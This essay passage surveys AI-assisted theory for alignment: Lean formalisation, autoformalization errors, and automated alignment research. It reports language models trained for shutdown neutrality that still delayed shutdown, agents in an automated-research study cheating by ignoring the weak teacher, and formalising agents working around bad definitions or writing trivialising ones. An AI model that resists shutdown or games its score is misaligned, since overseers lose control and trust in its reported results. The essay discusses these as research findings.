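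Some related theories have already produced predictions. Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on AIXI, predicted that language models would be reasonably good at continuing sequences from Solomonoff's prior without extra training, and reports that they apparently are. Wyeth calls the connection "very loose", and many other theories would also lead us to expect a good general predictor to do well. Shai and colleagues carried out a sharper test. They calculated the shape of a fractal from the theory of Bayesian updating and then found it inside a small transformer, where they could easily have found something else.

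An experiment can't refute a correct theorem, but it can show whether a trained system meets the theorem's assumptions. After Cullen and colleagues trained language models to be neutral, the models still often accepted a loss to delay shutdown, which a neutral agent would never do. Thornley's argument about neutral agents may be sound, but the training hadn't produced such agents, and checking the proof couldn't have shown that.

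## Whether AI systems can do this theoretical work

MIRI's theory team broke up in 2024 partly because the institute's leaders thought the work would take too long. AI systems have since become much faster than people at some of it. How much this helps depends on which part of the work was slow. For example, somebody had to come up with FairBot and see that cooperating with provable cooperators was a good way to define fair play precisely. Somebody then had to prove that two FairBots cooperate. For a computer to check the proof, somebody also has to translate it and every definition it uses into a formal language. At the end of 2026, AI systems are extremely good at proving, good at translating and much less reliable at choosing definitions.

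### Proving a stated theorem

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that every algorithm for the problem takes time that grows exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The result has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

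On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line per second without a break would take more than six months. Yet by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had full confidence in the proof, for four reasons:

1. Experts had checked that the formal statement in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean, really is the Riemann hypothesis.
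2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Computers can do nearly all the work in the last three checks, but the first needs people who understand what the statement means. That was manageable here because mathematicians have agreed since the nineteenth century on what the Riemann hypothesis is. If an AI instead delivered 17 million lines proving that some design is corrigible, the last three checks would work just as well, but people would still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they mean by corrigibility. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, describes this match as the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee. Utility indifference,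 for example, looked like a good formal answer to the shutdown problem until Soares and colleagues noticed that the agent might write software that ignores the shutdown button.

### Formalising known mathematics

Resolution, an alignment research organisation founded in 2026, used AI agents to formalise a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The theorem is about removing singularities, the places where a shape isn't smooth. For example, the curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at the origin. Every point on it has the form (t², t³) for some number t, so we can replace the curve with the smooth line of values of t. Hironaka showed that any shape defined by polynomial equations over ordinary numbers can be replaced with a smooth one in a similar way.

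The theorem matters to Resolution because the best settings of a neural network often form shapes with singularities. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the right output is always 0. The output is right whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the best settings form two lines that cross. Standard statistics assumes a single best setting, with the error rising smoothly on all sides. Singular learning theory covers cases where that assumption fails, and uses Hironaka's theorem to calculate how well a model should generalise under idealised training.

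Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how Resolution did it. A researcher and some agents wrote a short plan for people to read and a 112-page plan that divided the existing proof into small steps. One agent then directed others that worked out the mathematics, wrote the Lean code and checked that the project was on track. The work took about a week and produced roughly 600,000 lines for an estimated $135,000, or about 23 cents a line. Resolution reports that it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory. It hopes to use the theory to shape how models learn, which would help with predicting which alignment training will generalise, something nobody can do reliably. The method also works for agent foundations, where agents wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues' work on program games.

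People can have a formal proof without understanding it. In December, an anonymous sender gave two mathematicians about 4.5 million lines of Lean code proving versions of Hironaka's theorem for other number systems, including ones where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Bhatt and Kollár (2026), in *Resolutions*, report that the code compiled over several days. They also share explanations that a language model wrote by looking through the code, but don't guarantee that these match it. A proof like this settles whether the theorem is true, but it is less useful to someone like Altair, who proves things about agents in order to understand them.

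### Where formalisation goes wrong

Programmers who use Lean mark an unfinished proof with the word "sorry", and the work is formally complete when none remain. Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, had AI agents formalise a theorem by Alexander Grothendieck. The first version compiled without a "sorry", but an expert found serious problems with its definitions and with how general its theorems were. The agents revised it, and the researchers got a second expert review. The agents had responded well to criticisms that a computer could check, but were still weak at choosing definitions.

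In November, *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) compared three models with people working on Lean projects and found a similar pattern. The agents concentrated on filling the marked gaps, while people spread their changes more widely and more often reworked the larger parts of a project. About three-quarters of the items agents edited had no direct connection to anything else they changed in the same update, compared with about a third for people.

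A wrong definition can also survive for a long time. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), agents translated a logic textbook into formal language. One rule in the book lets us conclude that something is true of every x if we have proved it for an arbitrary x. The condition that x must be arbitrary comes at the end of a long definition. Without it, someone could assume that x is even and conclude that every number is even. An agent left the condition out, and checks missed the mistake. Later, the agent kept failing to prove a theorem and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert can trace the problem back to the missing condition.

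That mistake at least caused a failure someone could investigate, but the agents also wrote definitions so loose that later results became trivial to prove. When agents inherited a bad definition, they tended to work around it instead of fixing it. People can compare the code with the textbook, but a researcher trying to define agency for the first time has no such book.

### Why definitions are harder to automate

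A correct proof can make a poor definition hard to notice. A proof checker would accept Conant and Ashby's theorem about regulators, although the theorem's definition of a model includes constant functions. Someone has to compare that definition with what people normally mean by a model to see the problem.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis raises a similar question. OpenAI announced its own algorithm in October, and Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it beats trying every possibility only for inputs with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So the formal hypothesis is false, but this algorithm doesn't make any practical problem easier. Which of these facts matters depends on what we wanted "hard" to mean. Researchers in agent foundations often face the same choice. For example, a logical inductor's guarantees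 would still hold if it produced nonsense for its first million days.

Agent foundations researchers have tried using AI for their own work. In a LessWrong discussion that began in March 2026, one of them wrote that a colleague tried to hand tasks to language models at least once a day. The models were most useful for finding known results, and could sometimes combine a few of these into a technically difficult proof. They had also made coding much faster. But they were almost always useless on anything new, producing relevant-sounding words that didn't make sense together. When someone then asked about Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer was that it was too early to tell, although both were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

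Those are impressions from a few people, and models have improved greatly since. The formalisation studies are more systematic but test definitions of known concepts, so there is still little direct evidence on whether the best current models could find a good new definition of agency.

Better AI provers should still help people find definitions. RESI predicts that definitions and constructions will develop together, as they did in cryptography, because a new protocol can reveal the right concept and an impossibility result can show that a problem needs restating. If an AI can prove within an hour that a proposed definition of a model includes constant functions, researchers can discard the definition the same day. An AI could also look for proofs that two rival definitions are equivalent. Proofs of this kind gave mathematicians confidence in Turing's definition of computability.

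This would be harder to turn into a score for an AI to maximise. We could ask for a definition that classifies balls, trees, thermostats and chess programs correctly, but people disagree about some of these. A definition could also get every example right just by listing the answers. Penalising long definitions would help, but we still wouldn't know which short one to trust on a system unlike any of these examples.

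### Automated research with a score to aim at

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides alignment work into making a particular AI system more aligned, empirical research (running experiments), and conceptual research, which improves our understanding of what we are aiming for and how to measure it. He counts designing benchmarks as conceptual, although people usually do it as part of running experiments. He thinks AI agents will soon do a lot of empirical research, because it takes much the same skills as making AI more capable. Conceptual research is harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress.

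The best-known successes are empirical in this sense. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. This is a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The agents' score was

(result − weak teacher's result) / (best possible result − weak teacher's result).

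If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%, a score of 0.5 means the strong model is right 70% of the time. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, but it gave no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system. Some agents found ways to cheat. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the main bottleneck is shifting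 from having ideas to designing evaluations.

The later agents that found fixes for ten known alignment failures had three to five benchmarks to aim at for each failure. Chen and colleagues compared them with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to propose a method but couldn't test and revise it. The agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures for which people had proposed any. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help. But when the agents aimed at only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The agents' success therefore depended on earlier conceptual research, in which people had worked out several good ways to measure each failure.

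Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* why handing the conceptual part to AI could be dangerous even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. They call proving a theorem a "crisp" task, because experts can agree on whether someone has succeeded. Deciding what a result implies about a real AI system is "fuzzy", and people's judgement of it may be systematically wrong. If developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice.

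The mistakes may also be correlated. Suppose a safety argument uses three theorems, each with a 10% chance of relying on a definition that doesn't capture the intended concept. The chance that all three definitions fail is 1 in 1,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if the theorems share one definition. Having an AI prove a hundred more theorems from that shared definition wouldn't reduce the chance that it is wrong.

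### Starting work that people may not finish

Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that theory that would take people decades can still be worth starting even if powerful AI is only a few years away, because AI systems could continue the work. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct an AI to pursue it. Without some preliminary theory, they would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations and decision theory, which are less likely than interpretability to have uses soon.

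Resolution's project supports part of this argument. Its agents could do so much in a week because they followed a proof that mathematicians had already written. But that proof, of Hironaka's theorem, was complete, and it is less clear how much an AI would gain from a half-developed theory of agency. One commenter on Nesov's essay thinks short timelines make such research about ten times less useful, because the same people could be working on current AI systems or on policy. The commenter also warns that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI, and that theorists have an obvious motive for believing Nesov's argument.

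Another objection is that AI developers may never assign their systems to this work. If a company's leaders don't take a line of research seriously, they probably won't devote computing power to it, and the early work will be wasted. The commenter who raises this advises researchers to make their case convincing to people outside the field. A critic replies that several companies sell access to models nearly as good as their best, so outside researchers can use them without anyone's permission. Others answer that companies might stop selling access to their best models, or keep most of their computing power for themselves. If progress speeds up, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with much weaker systems.

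Researchers outside the large AI companies can probably get a lot of proving done, but they may have to wait for the systems best able to help with the concepts. One outside organisation formalised a major theorem for $135,000, which many research groups could afford, but an internal model at Anthropic found the 3-SAT algorithm.

This affects which unfinished work is worth leaving behind. A precise conjecture is useful because an AI may be able to settle it quickly. Counterexamples to earlier definitions, such as the bottle cap and the agent that manages the news, let people test any new proposal, including one from an AI they don't fully trust. Another commenter on Nesov's essay similarly prioritises developing ways to verify an approach before handing it over, and finding out whether it could ultimately work.
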